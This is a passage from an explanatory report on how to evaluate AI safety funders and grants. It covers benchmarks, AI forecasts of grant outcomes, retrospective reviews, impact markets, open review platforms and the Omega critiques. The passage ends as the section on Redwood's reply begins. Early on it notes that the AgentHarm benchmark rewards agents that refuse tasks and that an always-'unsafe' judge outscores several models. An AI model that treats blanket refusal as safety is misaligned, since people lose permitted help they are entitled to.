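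Desai and colleagues later ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them. They also found that safety benchmarks that claimed to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. Scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by another AI, predicted agreement between benchmarks better than subject matter did. They warn that this disagreement doesn't prove the benchmarks are poor, because a concept like bias may have several independent parts. But a group that improves a model's score on one bias benchmark can't assume its score would improve on another.

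The R-Judge benchmark tests how well a model judges whether records of an AI agent's behaviour are unsafe. Wang and colleagues showed that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model can do well by refusing the task or by being too incompetent to finish it. Wang and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first of 18 on AgentHarm but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge.

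*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls safety benchmark scores a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because researchers first turn safety into a set of test questions and then reduce the answers to a number. A donor who uses the score to judge the group that produced it adds a third step. Of the benchmarks the paper reviewed, 68% tested only single exchanges.

### An AI forecast of 18 grants

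A donor can try to forecast who will use a group's work instead of waiting to see. In August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, ran the tool on 18 AI safety proposals seeking funding. The employee who presented the results on the Effective Altruism Forum disclosed the connection, and both published accounts invite readers to try the product.

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes a tool that estimated, for each proposal, the chance that a named outsider would act on the project's new work by the end of 2028. The action had to be publicly documented and require substantial effort or resources. The staff left out projects that didn't suit this question, such as those meant to raise awareness, and defined the outsider and the action for each of the others. In eight of the 18 cases, a citation of the right kind is enough, although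 citing something requires very little of either.

The tool made three forecasts per proposal, assuming the donor gave nothing, part of the sum the project still needed, or all of it. Other donors might step in if this one gave nothing, so the difference between the forecasts is an estimate of the gift's counterfactual effect. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. On average, the tool ran 78 searches and read 39 pages per proposal.

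The last column of the table is a new calculation, the gain from the full gift divided by its size in millions of dollars.

| Proposal | Event by the end of 2028 | Partial and full gift | Chance with no, partial and full gift | Gain (points) | Points per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt 2 outputs | $20,000; $50,000 | 16%, 20%, 26% | 10 | 200 |
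| Understanding Trust | 2 safety groups adopt its research | $50,000; $144,000 | 22%, 28%, 33% | 11 | 76 |
| Standalone world-models | A recognised safety group adopts its outputs | $50,000; $200,000 | 21%, 29%, 34% | 13 | 65 |
| Token taxes | An official document cites its memo | $100,000; $370,000 | 41%, 52%, 62% | 21 | 57 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2 outside publications build on its research | $100,000; $400,000 | 38%, 45%, 55% | 17 | 43 |
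| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians back its campaign statements | $250,000; $1 million | 39%, 54%, 70% | 31 | 31 |
| Apart Research | 2 outside safety groups build on or cite its research | $200,000; $820,000 | 37%, 47%, 59% | 22 | 27 |
| AI Digest | 3 citations in government, national media or policy work | $150,000; $682,000 | 47%, 55%, 65% | 18 | 26 |
| Foresight Institute AI Nodes | Outside safety groups adopt 2 outputs | $125,000; $503,000 | 16%, 21%, 29% | 13 | 26 |
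| AI Futures Project | 2 official government uses of its materials | $150,000; $456,000 | 43%, 47%, 52% | 9 | 20 |
| PauseAI US | 10 members of Congress sign its letter | $100,000; $450,000 | 7%, 10%, 15% | 8 | 18 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | 2 official proceedings cite its journalism | $50,000; $171,000 | 78%, 79%, 81% | 3 | 18 |
| Evitable | 2 politicians or civil society groups join or cite its campaigns | $300,000; $1.49 million | 57%, 71%, 83% | 26 | 17 |
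| Palisade Research | 2 US hearings or government publications cite its findings | $250,000; $1.13 million | 40%, 48%, 59% | 19 | 17 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses, pilots or cites its outputs | $250,000; $2.47 million | 11%, 16%, 27% | 16 | 6 |
| Transluce | 2 AI companies or institutes document using its tools | $500,000; $1.96 million | 21%, 25%, 31% | 10 | 5 |
| Timaeus | 2 outside safety groups use its methods | $150,000; $589,000 | 46%, 47%, 49% | 3 | 5 |
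| Forethought | 2 official documents act on its research | $500,000; $2.9 million | 12%, 15%, 21% | 9 | 3 |

FutureSearch sorted its table by total gain, which put ControlAI first with 31 percentage points for $1 million. Per dollar, AI Safety Camp is first, with 10 points for $50,000, and ControlAI is sixth. The camp's rate equals 200 points per $1 million, but it can't hold at that scale because the camp's chance starts at 16% and can rise by at most 84 points. The camp also asked for only $50,000. The gain per dollar also depends on the size of the gift. ControlAI's first $250,000 brings 15 points, or 60 per $1 million, while the remaining $750,000 brings 16, or about 21 per $1 million.

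Neither ranking shows which project is worth more, because the events have different values. Comparing the projects requires judging whether support from 250 parliamentarians would reduce the risk more than two adopted research outputs would. FutureSearch warns that its order doesn't imply worthiness.

The gains also depend on the targets FutureSearch chose. It thought ControlAI had 120 to 130 supporters who met its conditions. If the target had been 140, the gain would have been small because ControlAI would probably have reached it without the gift. The gain would also have been small for a target of 1,000, which ControlAI would almost certainly miss even with the gift. The Tarbell Center already had a 78% chance of getting its two citations. A gift might help it produce much more good journalism and still raise that chance by only three percentage points.

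A donation can even raise the proxy without increasing use. Transluce, which makes tools for examining how AI models behave, reports that many people use its tool Docent, but the Transluce forecast counts only use that companies or government institutes document publicly. FutureSearch expected a donation to help mainly by pushing companies to disclose more about their tests. More disclosure might be good, but it would raise the proxy even if nobody used Docent more.

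FutureSearch compared three of its results with those of Claude Code, an ordinary AI agent given the same questions. Claude put ControlAI's chance without a gift at 55%, compared with FutureSearch's 39%, because it accepted the group's own count of supporters. It put the GPAI Policy Lab's at 28%, compared with 11%, partly because it found that the lab's head advises the EU on enforcing its AI law, which FutureSearch's tool had missed. That 17-point difference is larger than the gain forecast for 11 of the 18 proposals. The gains may be more reliable than the starting points, since some errors affect all three forecasts for a project equally. FutureSearch's forecaster has, by the company's own account, beaten leading AI agents on thousands of other questions.

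At the end of 2028, people will be able to check whether each event happened, but not any of the gains, because each project will have received only one of the three sums. Hundreds of such forecasts could show whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, but the 18 proposals are far too few.

*AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a similar idea that uses bets. The organisers of MARS, a training programme in Cambridge, invited people to bet on how well each proposed research project would do if chosen, and planned to run the projects with the best odds. Here too, the rejected projects will produce no results to compare with those of the chosen ones.

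### Going back to old grants

A few years after making grants, a funder can look at what its grantees did. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) did this for two of the fund's grant rounds, mainly with short searches of Google and two forums. He skipped five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 by how they had turned out.

| Result | Grants | Money |
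| --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Between 48% and 74% of the 23 grants met expectations, depending on how many of the six unclear ones succeeded. Sempere at first assumed that projects with no trace online had failed, but when he followed up on some, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A reviewer who only searches the web will therefore underrate people who are bad at publicity.

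The categories also depend on what Sempere expected. A modest project that does what it promised ranks above an ambitious one that achieves half of its plan, even if that half is worth more. Sempere also usually had to judge success by another proxy. Robert Miles's videos went from about 20,000 views each to 107,000 after his grant, so Sempere counted the grant as more successful than expected, but he couldn't tell whether the viewers became researchers or donors.

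He did find that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better, a pattern that a funder can use.

Reviewers who know how a project ended tend to think the outcome was predictable, a tendency psychologists call *hindsight bias*. The best protection is a record of what the funder thought when it made the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report gives reasons for $875,150 of grants to 21 recipients. Sempere reviewed some of these grants two years later. He found the reasoning for some opaque, but for others he could compare the results with the original case for funding them.

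Luck also makes it hard to judge a grant by its result. Grants with a 20% chance of a very valuable result can be worth making, even though about four in five will fail. Reviewers should therefore judge the decision separately from the outcome. Sempere thought the disappointing success rate he found might mean that the fund had taken about the right amount of risk.

Manifund reviewed some of its own AI safety grants in 2025. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Jesse Richardson, who had just joined Manifund, praised three grants, which went to the interpretability group Timaeus, the newsletter ChinaTalk and the 2024 *Shallow review*. The published version, *What makes a good "regrant"?*, also covers some grants that were less good fits. Richardson called his opinions "low-confidence hot takes" and used the post to ask for donations.

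He acknowledged that the 2024 edition of the *Shallow review* got about half as many upvotes as the first, and that one of its funders thought less of the grant than he did. He said he would still have supported it had he known the result in advance. It is useful for a reviewer to ask whether a funder would have made the same decision knowing the result, although this doesn't remove hindsight bias.

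The grant to Timaeus was meant to find out whether developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training, was worth pursuing. Richardson thought it was. A convincing negative result would also have been a success by that standard, since it would have saved other people years of work. DeepMind's disappointing test of sparse autoencoders had that kind of value. But a group that reports a negative result has no growing organisation to show for it and is unlikely to appear on a list of best grants.

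### Paying for results afterwards

Some people have tried funding projects based on their results. In 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the prediction site Manifold Markets ran a small *impact market*. Investors paid for 18 projects in return for shares of the credit. About six months later, judges decided what the results were worth, and Alexander bought the shares at that price. This meant that the investors, rather than the funder, had to predict which projects would succeed. All the projects were about forecasting, so the trial is evidence about the funding method, not about AI safety.

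Five judges valued each project, and the organisers used the median. At those prices only one project made a profit, a University of Maryland course for which an investor had paid $300. The judges valued it at $7,500 because 60 students came instead of the expected ten. Alexander and Austin Chen of Manifold then raised their offers for two other projects they liked. Investors had spent $33,220 on work that the judges valued at between $21,125 and $31,125. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10.

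The judges doubted their own numbers. In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, Chen wrote that someone could probably persuade him to double or halve any of his valuations, though he trusted his ranking somewhat more. He noticed that a project's cost influenced him when he was supposed to be judging what it had achieved. Much of the judging consisted of checking whether people had delivered what they promised. Alexander calculated that the Maryland course could be worth $100,000 if a few of its students spent their lives donating to good causes or working for them, but he distrusted a method that made every educational project look so much better than everything else.

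The judges disagreed most about an unfinished impact market for journalism in India. The median of their five valuations was $1,000, but Marcus Abramovitch, who later co-wrote the study of AI safety YouTubers, valued it at $50,000. He explained in the Astral Codex Ten comments that he saw a 5–10% chance of the project being worth more than $1 million. If he was right, $50,000 was a reasonable price, and using the median would undervalue every project of this kind. But using the average would have meant paying at least $10,000 for a project worth very little if he was wrong. Judging projects afterwards was supposed to make such predictions unnecessary, but the judges still had to predict because this project wasn't finished.

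A reader objected that investors who get paid after six months will avoid projects that need ten years, however valuable. In AI safety, that would favour videos and courses over theoretical research. Alexander replied that he had chosen a short period to learn something quickly.

Still, the judges learned from waiting. When the Base Rate Times, a news site built on prediction markets, applied, Chen thought it looked like a scam, and no investor backed it. Its founder built it with his own money, and Chen later thought it was one of three projects that held almost all of the round's value.

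### One success that pays for everything

If a few grants do most of the good, a funder might only need to show that it made one of them. Manifund made this argument when raising money for its 2026 grants, writing that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Its main example is the $143,000 that its regrantors gave Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus merged into Resolution in 2026, and Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million.

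Manifund values Timaeus as if it had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At that rate, the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regrantors had given away in total.

The calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, the grant no longer covers the $5.2 million. Manifund also leaves out that a start-up's early investors own a smaller share each time the company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a 20% stake in new shares each year, the first investors' stake would have shrunk by about half by 2026, and the $143,000 would be worth $3.9 million.

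More importantly, the $160 million from Coefficient Giving shows that the funder had a high opinion of Resolution, but not that either group has made AI safer. The early grant's counterfactual impact is also much smaller than Timaeus's total impact. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found other money, and that Manifund's grant let it start several months sooner. Those months may have been very valuable, but the start-up calculation doesn't measure their value.

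Chance can also produce a success. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects. If every project had a 1% chance of becoming an outstanding success, a funder who picked 201 at random would have an 87% chance of backing at least one. The six successes in Manifund's 2026 appeal received about $740,000, roughly a seventh of the money, and a donor also needs to know what happened to the rest. Manifund makes this easier to check than most funders do, because it publishes every grant.

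The argument holds in principle. If one grant did more good than all the others cost, and none did serious harm, the programme was worth its money. But a donor in 2026 is paying for the next set of grants, and needs evidence that the regrantors choose better than somebody else would. That evidence builds up slowly, because even a good funder whose grants each have a 2% chance of a huge success has a 67% chance of seeing none in its first 20 grants.

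### Records to keep now

A funder that wants a fair review in 2031 has to start collecting the evidence in 2026. For each application it should keep:

- the application itself, including those it refuses, and each reviewer's score from before any discussion;
- the sum, what the money would pay for, and which other funders might have paid;
- a few forecasts of events that an outsider could check, each with a date and with probabilities for the project with and without the grant;
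- the negative result that would be worth having, and whose plans it would change;
- any harm the reviewers thought the project could do;
- copies of what the project produced, including unpublished work if the grantee agrees.

For the invented monitoring group, the funder might write that there is a 30% chance that an AI company will use the method by the end of 2029 with the grant, and a 10% chance without it. It might add that if the monitor misses most of the planted flaws, a clear report of this would count as a success, because two companies have said they would then try something else. If a company does adopt the method, the funder should immediately ask the company's security staff what they would have used otherwise, because they may not remember in 2031.

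After a funder has made 50 grants, each with a 30% forecast, about 15 of the forecast events should have happened. A count from 9 to 21 would be consistent with honest forecasts and ordinary luck, while a count of three would mean the funder had been far too optimistic.

The funder can reduce hindsight bias by asking new reviewers who don't know the results which of the old applications they would support. This works badly for projects that have become famous. Someone outside the organisation should also keep a copy of the records, because a fund may close before its grants can be reviewed. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, seven years after making some of the grants Sempere examined.

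## What publication gains and what it costs

A funder can keep careful records of its applications, scores and forecasts without showing them to anyone. People who want funders to be "more transparent" often don't say which records they want to see. A funder could publish its criteria, its scores, the reasons for those scores, or the evidence its reviewers looked at.

| What the funder publishes | For the invented monitoring group | What a reader can do with it |
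| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | "We fund methods that an AI company is likely to adopt" | Decide whether to apply, or argue that the standard is wrong |
| Scores | 2 out of 5 for likely adoption | Compare the group with others |
| Reasons | The group named a company, but nobody there had read its plan | Check whether the low score still makes sense |
| Evidence | The proposal, the budget and notes of a call with the company | Reach a different verdict |

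Some funders already publish reasons, scores or evidence without the other two. Founders Pledge gives reasons for its AI grants but no scores. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the amounts its recommenders arrive at, which work somewhat like scores. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, provides evidence but no verdict.

An argument against publishing one part of an evaluation may not apply to the others. A think tank that briefs ministers in confidence has a good case against publishing the evidence, but not against publishing the criteria. A funder that fears applicants will game its standard has a reason to keep the criteria vague, but it could still explain a decision it has already made. If the funder worries that readers might trust a score too much, it can publish its reasons without the score.

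### What outsiders gain

*How (not) to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, a 2026 post by a philanthropic adviser, describes the pitches donors receive when they have few published judgements to go by. Someone in a WhatsApp group asked for recommendations to pass on to Anthropic employees. Everyone, including the adviser, replied with their own charity, fund or pet project, and many of the suggestions didn't fit the request. Employees of AI companies told the adviser that they each got up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. New donors can't dismiss most of these pitches as quickly as an experienced grantmaker could.

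Funders also repeat each other's work. Suppose 20 donors each spend 30 hours investigating the same organisation, 600 hours in all. If one of them published its reasons and evidence, and the other 19 each spent five hours checking them, the total would be 125 hours. The organisation would also have fewer calls to answer. A published score wouldn't save nearly as much time, because a careful donor would have to redo the investigation to find out whether to believe it. (The donors would now share the first one's mistakes, so a few independent investigations are still worth paying for.)

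Applicants gain most from the criteria, as Green-Lowe argued when he proposed rubrics. Open Philanthropy's *Reflecting on our recent effective giving* gives a small example from another field. After its first open call for groups that raise money for effective charities, the funder found that applicants estimated their counterfactual impact in many different ways, and it considered setting and sharing clearer standards. Without such standards, a funder has to compare estimates that mean different things, and applicants can't know which method it prefers.

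Publication also lets strangers find mistakes, as the video maker did with his viewing figures, and reuse the evidence. Manifund's whole record of regrants is public, and its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes how staff asked an AI agent, Claude Cowork, to rank the best ones in retrospect. They included its top five and its eighth choice in their list of successes. A critic could give the same record to a different model and ask for the worst grants.

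### Adverse selection

The projects still looking for money may be the ones that better-informed funders have refused. Economists call this *adverse selection*. Insurers have a similar problem because people who know they are ill are the most eager to buy health insurance.

Suppose 100 projects apply to an experienced funder, and 40 of them are good. The funder pays for 80% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones, which leaves 8 good projects and 48 bad ones for other donors. A donor who picks one at random then has a 14% chance of getting a good one, compared with 40% before the funder made its choices.

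Now suppose the funder publishes a sentence about each refusal, but no scores. It describes 18 of the 56 refused projects as "sound, but outside our plans", and 6 of those 18 are good. A donor who picks from these has a 33% chance of getting a good project, which is more than double the chance without the sentences.

In *ACX Grants Results*, Scott Alexander described this kind of reasoning among some of the reviewers for a grants programme he ran through his blog. They argued against projects that looked excellent, because anyone clever enough to attempt one would know of a more suitable funder and would be using Alexander as a backup. If the other funder refused, they said, that was strong evidence against the project, so he should refuse it too. Alexander said he had no idea whether things really worked this way.

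The argument depends on why the other funder refused, which an outsider usually can't see. In *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) Alexander wrote that he had passed over several AI alignment applications because he couldn't fully evaluate them. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, unsure of its income, put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar. Anyone who took these decisions as verdicts on the projects would have been wrong. If a second funder made that mistake and refused a project too, a third might count two refusals against it, although the second had only copied the first.

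Publishing a list of refusals without reasons could make adverse selection worse, because more funders would learn that somebody had said no but not why.

### Twenty hours on a "GiveWell for AI Safety"

In *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* (2025), Lydia Nottingham set out to evaluate the cost-effectiveness of marginal donations to AI safety nonprofits. There were more than 50, too many to evaluate at once. She credited Larks, Neel Nanda and Linch Zhang with explaining the problem of adverse selection.

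She narrowed her search to groups that try to make very advanced AI systems safer in themselves. She thought this work was harder for outsiders to follow and that other funders paid less attention to evaluating it. She listed 13 groups and checked whether each one accepted donations online, was publicly asking for them, had used Manifund, and had fewer than ten full-time staff. Six were asking for money: the Center for AI Safety, Simplex, Orthogonal, Coordinal Research, Luthien and CORAL. She had found Coordinal Research and Luthien only because they had looked for funding on Manifund.

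Nottingham didn't estimate cost-effectiveness for any of the six or rank them. She said that with more than 100 hours instead of 20, she would expect to write quite different things. More reading would have helped, but some of what she wanted to know was private. She knew that Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus several months after Manifund did, but not whether it had refused the other groups or they had never applied. Longview featured only three of its AI grants, too few for her to work out how it made decisions.

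A list of who needs money is still useful, though it soon goes out of date. Nottingham's table listed neither Timaeus nor Transluce as publicly seeking donations. By August 2026 both were among the 18 proposals in FutureSearch's forecasts.

She realised that Manifund didn't have the staff to evaluate every organisation, so she suggested easier ways to get information from people who already had it. Manifund could ask organisations why they hadn't found money elsewhere, and invite other funders to publish their criteria. Experts could react to a project with one click, choosing from labels such as "Right idea, wrong team". That label gives a donor much more information than a refusal does.

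### Why nobody had built one

In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone published cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities. Several people who answered worked for funders.

Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, who had worked at GiveWell, thought that probably far fewer small and medium-sized donors would respond to such estimates than in global health. She also pointed out that comparing AI safety with GiveWell's charities means taking a position on hard philosophical questions, such as how much future people matter. Her first reason has weakened since Anthropic's shares began trading. The second matters less to a donor who has already decided to give to AI safety.

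Austin Chen of Manifund compared the field to early start-up investing, where investors bet on unproven teams and have little data to analyse. He wrote that AI safety is also close-knit, so people share impressions by word of mouth. Few people are good at this sort of analysis, and those who are need a thick skin to publish criticism of people they know. He thought Open Philanthropy and Longview had little incentive to publish their analyses, because they would get funding anyway and publication would only expose them to risk.

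A respondent from Longview said the organisation advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, and that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates. So some of the analysis exists, but smaller donors can't read it. Another respondent, who offered to make estimates for a fee, wanted people to make more of them even though they would be very rough.

Chen's explanation, that publishing brings a funder trouble and no money, seems the most important one for this question. A funder worried only about rough estimates could publish them with a warning. If Chen is right, better methods won't lead funders to publish, and somebody would have to pay an evaluator specifically to do it.

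### The costs, and how to reduce them

Reviewers become less candid when they know that the applicant will read the review, especially if they might work together next year. A funder can reduce this problem by publishing the reasons without the reviewers' names. Open Philanthropy published outside reviews of MIRI's papers without naming the reviewers, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lets each recommender decide whether to be named. Nottingham suggested that a platform verify its experts and then let them comment anonymously, though this has its own problems in a small field. Keeping reviews private also protects candour, but donors who can't read a candid review can't tell whether it was careful or wrong.

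Publishing a poorly supported score can also give it authority, and the first public evaluator would be especially influential because readers would have nothing to compare its scores with. Stating the uncertainty, as Chen did with his valuations of forecasting projects, helps a bit. A second evaluator would help more, because if one gives an organisation a 4 and the other a 2, readers will see that neither score is a measurement.

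Some evaluators get around the problem by publishing reasons and no overall score. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recommended organisations he had come across partly as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He marked the ones he was most confident in, but warned that he hadn't had time to investigate every promising application seriously and had relied a lot on rules of thumb. His post gave small donors some of an insider's knowledge but, much like Larks's reviews, it depended on one busy person. In December 2026, just after Anthropic's listing had created many new potential donors, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Giving Tuesday* that he hadn't had time to renew the list that season.

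Mowshowitz also offered to remove any organisation that asked, for any reason. This protects young projects, because one bad review could end a project with two staff and three months of money, even if the reviewer was wrong or the team fixed the problem a week later. But when an evaluator publishes only praise, a missing organisation could be bad, unknown to the evaluator or unwilling to be listed. A better protection is to date the review, say how long the reviewer spent on it, and let the project respond. If impressions travel by word of mouth, as Chen says, a young project can lose its funding over a bad opinion even without a public review, and it may never hear of that opinion.

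Some policy work cannot be done without secrecy, and the political risk has grown. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described organisations linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A detailed public evaluation of a lobbying group's plans could help the people lobbying against it. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* leaves out some grantees for confidentiality. A funder that does this could still publish its criteria, along with the number and total value of the grants it has withheld. Readers could then trust the public record as a fair picture if the funder withheld 5% of its money, but not if it withheld 60%.

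Finally, organisations learn to look good to evaluators. The adviser who wrote about Anthropic's staff told charities to become "legibly excellent", meaning highly rated by evaluators those donors already trust, and thought this would probably make them better organisations too. That may be true when the evaluator looks closely, but good work can be hard to explain, and polishing a theory of change takes time away from research. Keeping evaluations private doesn't remove the incentive to look good, though. According to a definition the adviser quotes, a project is legible if a funder can assess it with tools the funder already trusts, which include a familiar credential or a warm introduction from someone in the funder's network. Those tools favour people with the right connections, while a published standard at least lets others know what to aim for.

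### The grantmaking.ai round

In 2026 a small team tested a much more open process through a platform called grantmaking.ai. The donor Anton Makiievskyi paid for it, Matt Brooks led the platform's development, and Austin Chen advised them. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database where each AI safety organisation keeps one up-to-date profile and experienced reviewers publish their top picks with explanations. The team hoped a new donor with $500,000 could quickly find about 15 projects that several trusted people thought excellent and that still needed money.

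*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced the first round on 29 June. The round offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, a size that large funders often find too small to evaluate economically. The reviewers were Gavin Leech of Arb Research, Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, and Marcus Abramovitch, who co-wrote the study of AI safety YouTubers. The team set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away. The remaining $900,000 could fund from 18 grants of the largest size to 180 of the smallest. The reviewers had 15 days between the priority deadline and final decisions.

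The round was less open than first planned. Before the launch, the team had promised to publish all applications, reviews and funding decisions. By 29 June, applications were only "mostly public" because applicants could keep sensitive details private. Reviewers could also make private comments, which funders could ask to see. This is probably a sensible compromise, but outsiders may see the evidence without the reviewers' most candid reasons.

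The team also hadn't decided how to handle negative comments. When asked about the platform's downsides, they said public criticism could be a useful signal but might harm people and projects. They were considering having an AI check the comments, or showing criticism only to verified funders. They also worried about low-quality reviews leading to harmful grants, and about popularity contests.

If the platform hides criticism from the public, its pages will show only praise, and a small donor won't be able to tell whether a project has no critics or the criticism is hidden. Showing criticism only to verified funders would protect them from adverse selection, but the project couldn't correct false claims it wasn't allowed to read. One solution would be to show the project every criticism and let each critic decide whether the public sees it too.

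Final decisions were due by 28 July. Web and news searches in late 2026 found no published results or reviews from the round, so it isn't yet evidence for or against openness. The promised quarterly updates from grantees could eventually provide some, if they include projects that went badly.

Lightcone Commons, which the team behind the forum LessWrong launched in July 2026, shares evaluations with funders instead of the public. The team expected it to handle about $20 million in its first round, and anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year could join. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that funders can see every application and almost every evaluation before they commit any money. They can also read records of the evaluators' debates to judge how far to trust each evaluator. The platform also takes applications from grantmaking.ai.

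This solves much of the problem for a donor with $100,000, who no longer has to repeat the inquiry or guess why others refused. It does much less for a donor with $1,000, or for an applicant who wants to know what standard they must meet. It also gives fewer people a chance to notice a mistake. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors allocate through them, or $20,000 on $1 million. This gives them an incentive to impress donors, who may or may not be good at recognising sound judgement.

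### Herding

On grantmaking.ai, reviewers could see one another's scores. A reader of the launch post worried that reviewers would anchor on the first few comments or on well-known names, and suggested collecting everyone's first opinion privately. The team replied that they had considered hiding the scores but decided not to for this round.

People are *herding* when they follow others' judgements instead of adding their own. Suppose each of three reviewers can tell a good project from a bad one 70% of the time, and half of all projects are good. If they judge independently, the majority is right 78% of the time, and when all three agree, they are right 93% of the time. But if the second and third reviewers copy the first, all three always agree and are right only 70% of the time. A donor who sees three matching scores can't tell whether the reviewers judged independently or copied.

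This could be worse in public, where a hundred commenters might follow one famous reviewer. The $100,000 for commenters gives them a reason to write something useful, but they may also think it safer to agree with the people who will choose the winners.

The remedy, as with a closed panel, is to record everyone's scores before any discussion. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommenders specify how much they value each application before they discuss and update their evaluations. They vote on which topics to discuss so they can focus on the disagreements that matter most. A public platform could also collect scores before discussion by hiding all scores and comments for the first week.

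### Testing whether openness helps

The same reader wondered whether a public process leads to better decisions or only more transparent ones. A funder could find out by running a public and a private process at the same time.

All applicants would agree in advance that the funder might publish their applications. Every reviewer would score every application privately. The funder would then open a random half of the applications to public comment, while the reviewers discussed the other half among themselves for the same length of time. Afterwards, the reviewers would score every application again. Two years later, judges who didn't know which applications had been public would assess what each project had achieved, including rejected projects that went ahead with other funding.

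If openness helps, the second scores should predict the results better for the public half than for the private half. Suppose the correlation between scores and results is 0.2 for the private half and 0.4 for the public half, a big improvement. The funder would still need about 325 applications with known results in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The grantmaking.ai team hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well. At that rate, the team might collect enough applications within a year or so, but it would then have to wait for the results.

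A quicker test would cover only decisions that public comments reversed. For each one, the funder would give an independent expert the complete file, without saying which decision came first, and ask which was right. The file would have to include the facts that commenters uncovered, but not their opinions or names. If the experts preferred the later decision in 40 out of 60 cases, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If they preferred it in 33, the comments might have changed decisions without improving them. The funder should run the same test on decisions that changed in private discussion, because any second look might improve a decision.

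Neither test would measure how openness affects who applies. A researcher who has a sensitive project or fears public criticism might not apply, and so would never enter the experiment. To measure this effect, the funder could alternate public and private rounds and compare the applications it gets. It could also ask people who abandoned an application why they did.

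## Fairness to the organisations and independence of the evaluators

In 2023 an anonymous group calling itself Omega published long critiques of two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture. Most public reviewers in the field had signed their names and kept their harshest opinions to themselves, but Omega stayed anonymous and published its harshest opinions. The arguments that followed are a good guide to what a fair negative review would need.

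### What Omega set out to do

Omega thought that people in AI safety mostly criticised organisations in private, where newcomers couldn't hear the criticism. A graduate looking for a first job would therefore judge employers by their fame, which depends a lot on funding and press coverage. Omega wanted to tell junior researchers what well-connected people already knew.

The evaluators chose organisations that received more than $10 million a year and had had little outside evaluation. Organisations of this size influence the whole field and can answer a critique without using much of their staff's time. They should also have produced some results, since $10 million pays 33 people for a year at $300,000 each, whereas a start-up's first funding round is usually between $0.5 million and $1.5 million.

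Both organisations were close to the threshold. Redwood had received just over $21 million in about two years, but a third of this was for Constellation, an office it ran for several organisations. Excluding the office, its funding was about $7 million a year. Conjecture, a company in London, had raised roughly $10 million in 2022.

The evaluators used several criteria, including research quality, staff experience, management and workplace culture, and did not combine them into a score. They compared each organisation's research with the best work they knew and with academic research.

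### The Redwood critique

Omega thought Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers and blamed this for at least two disruptive changes of direction. Redwood once tried to train a language model never to continue a story with someone getting hurt, and its staff wrote that they had fallen well short of this goal. Omega was not surprised, because hundreds of researchers had failed at similar problems for almost a decade.

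Redwood's evaluators were impressed by one of its interpretability papers, but thought it no better than a paper written mainly by two independent researchers or another by two PhD students. They also estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year, and did not think Redwood's output was 3.5 times better.

That figure seems to include the money for the office. Omega later suggested that readers use $14 million for Redwood's own work, which would make its funding about 2.3 times the center's. But only about half of the center's researchers worked on catastrophic risks, and counting only half of the center's money raises the ratio to about 4.7. The comparison depends heavily on which money is counted, and the critics acknowledged that Redwood looked better when compared by staff numbers.

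In the comments, they estimated that Redwood could have done equally good research for $4 million to $8 million over two years. They also estimated that 25–30% of its spending had gone on expanding projects before it had a clear agenda. Saving all of that would still have left costs of about $10 million, so getting down to $4 million would have depended mostly on other savings, such as avoiding failed projects.

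The critique also described close ties between Redwood and Open Philanthropy, which had given Redwood $20 million. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked in Redwood's office. The critics reported personal relationships between people at the two organisations. They suggested that these conflicts of interest might partly explain why such a young organisation had received so much money.

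They based their allegations about the workplace on conversations with current and former staff and people who used the office. They alleged that burnout was common, that some trial periods lasted months, and that Redwood had dismissed people with little warning after something bad in their lives had made them less productive. They withheld some details to protect their sources. Redwood told them privately that it disagreed with their claim that its leaders did not see workplace culture as a priority.

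### Redwood's reply and the corrections

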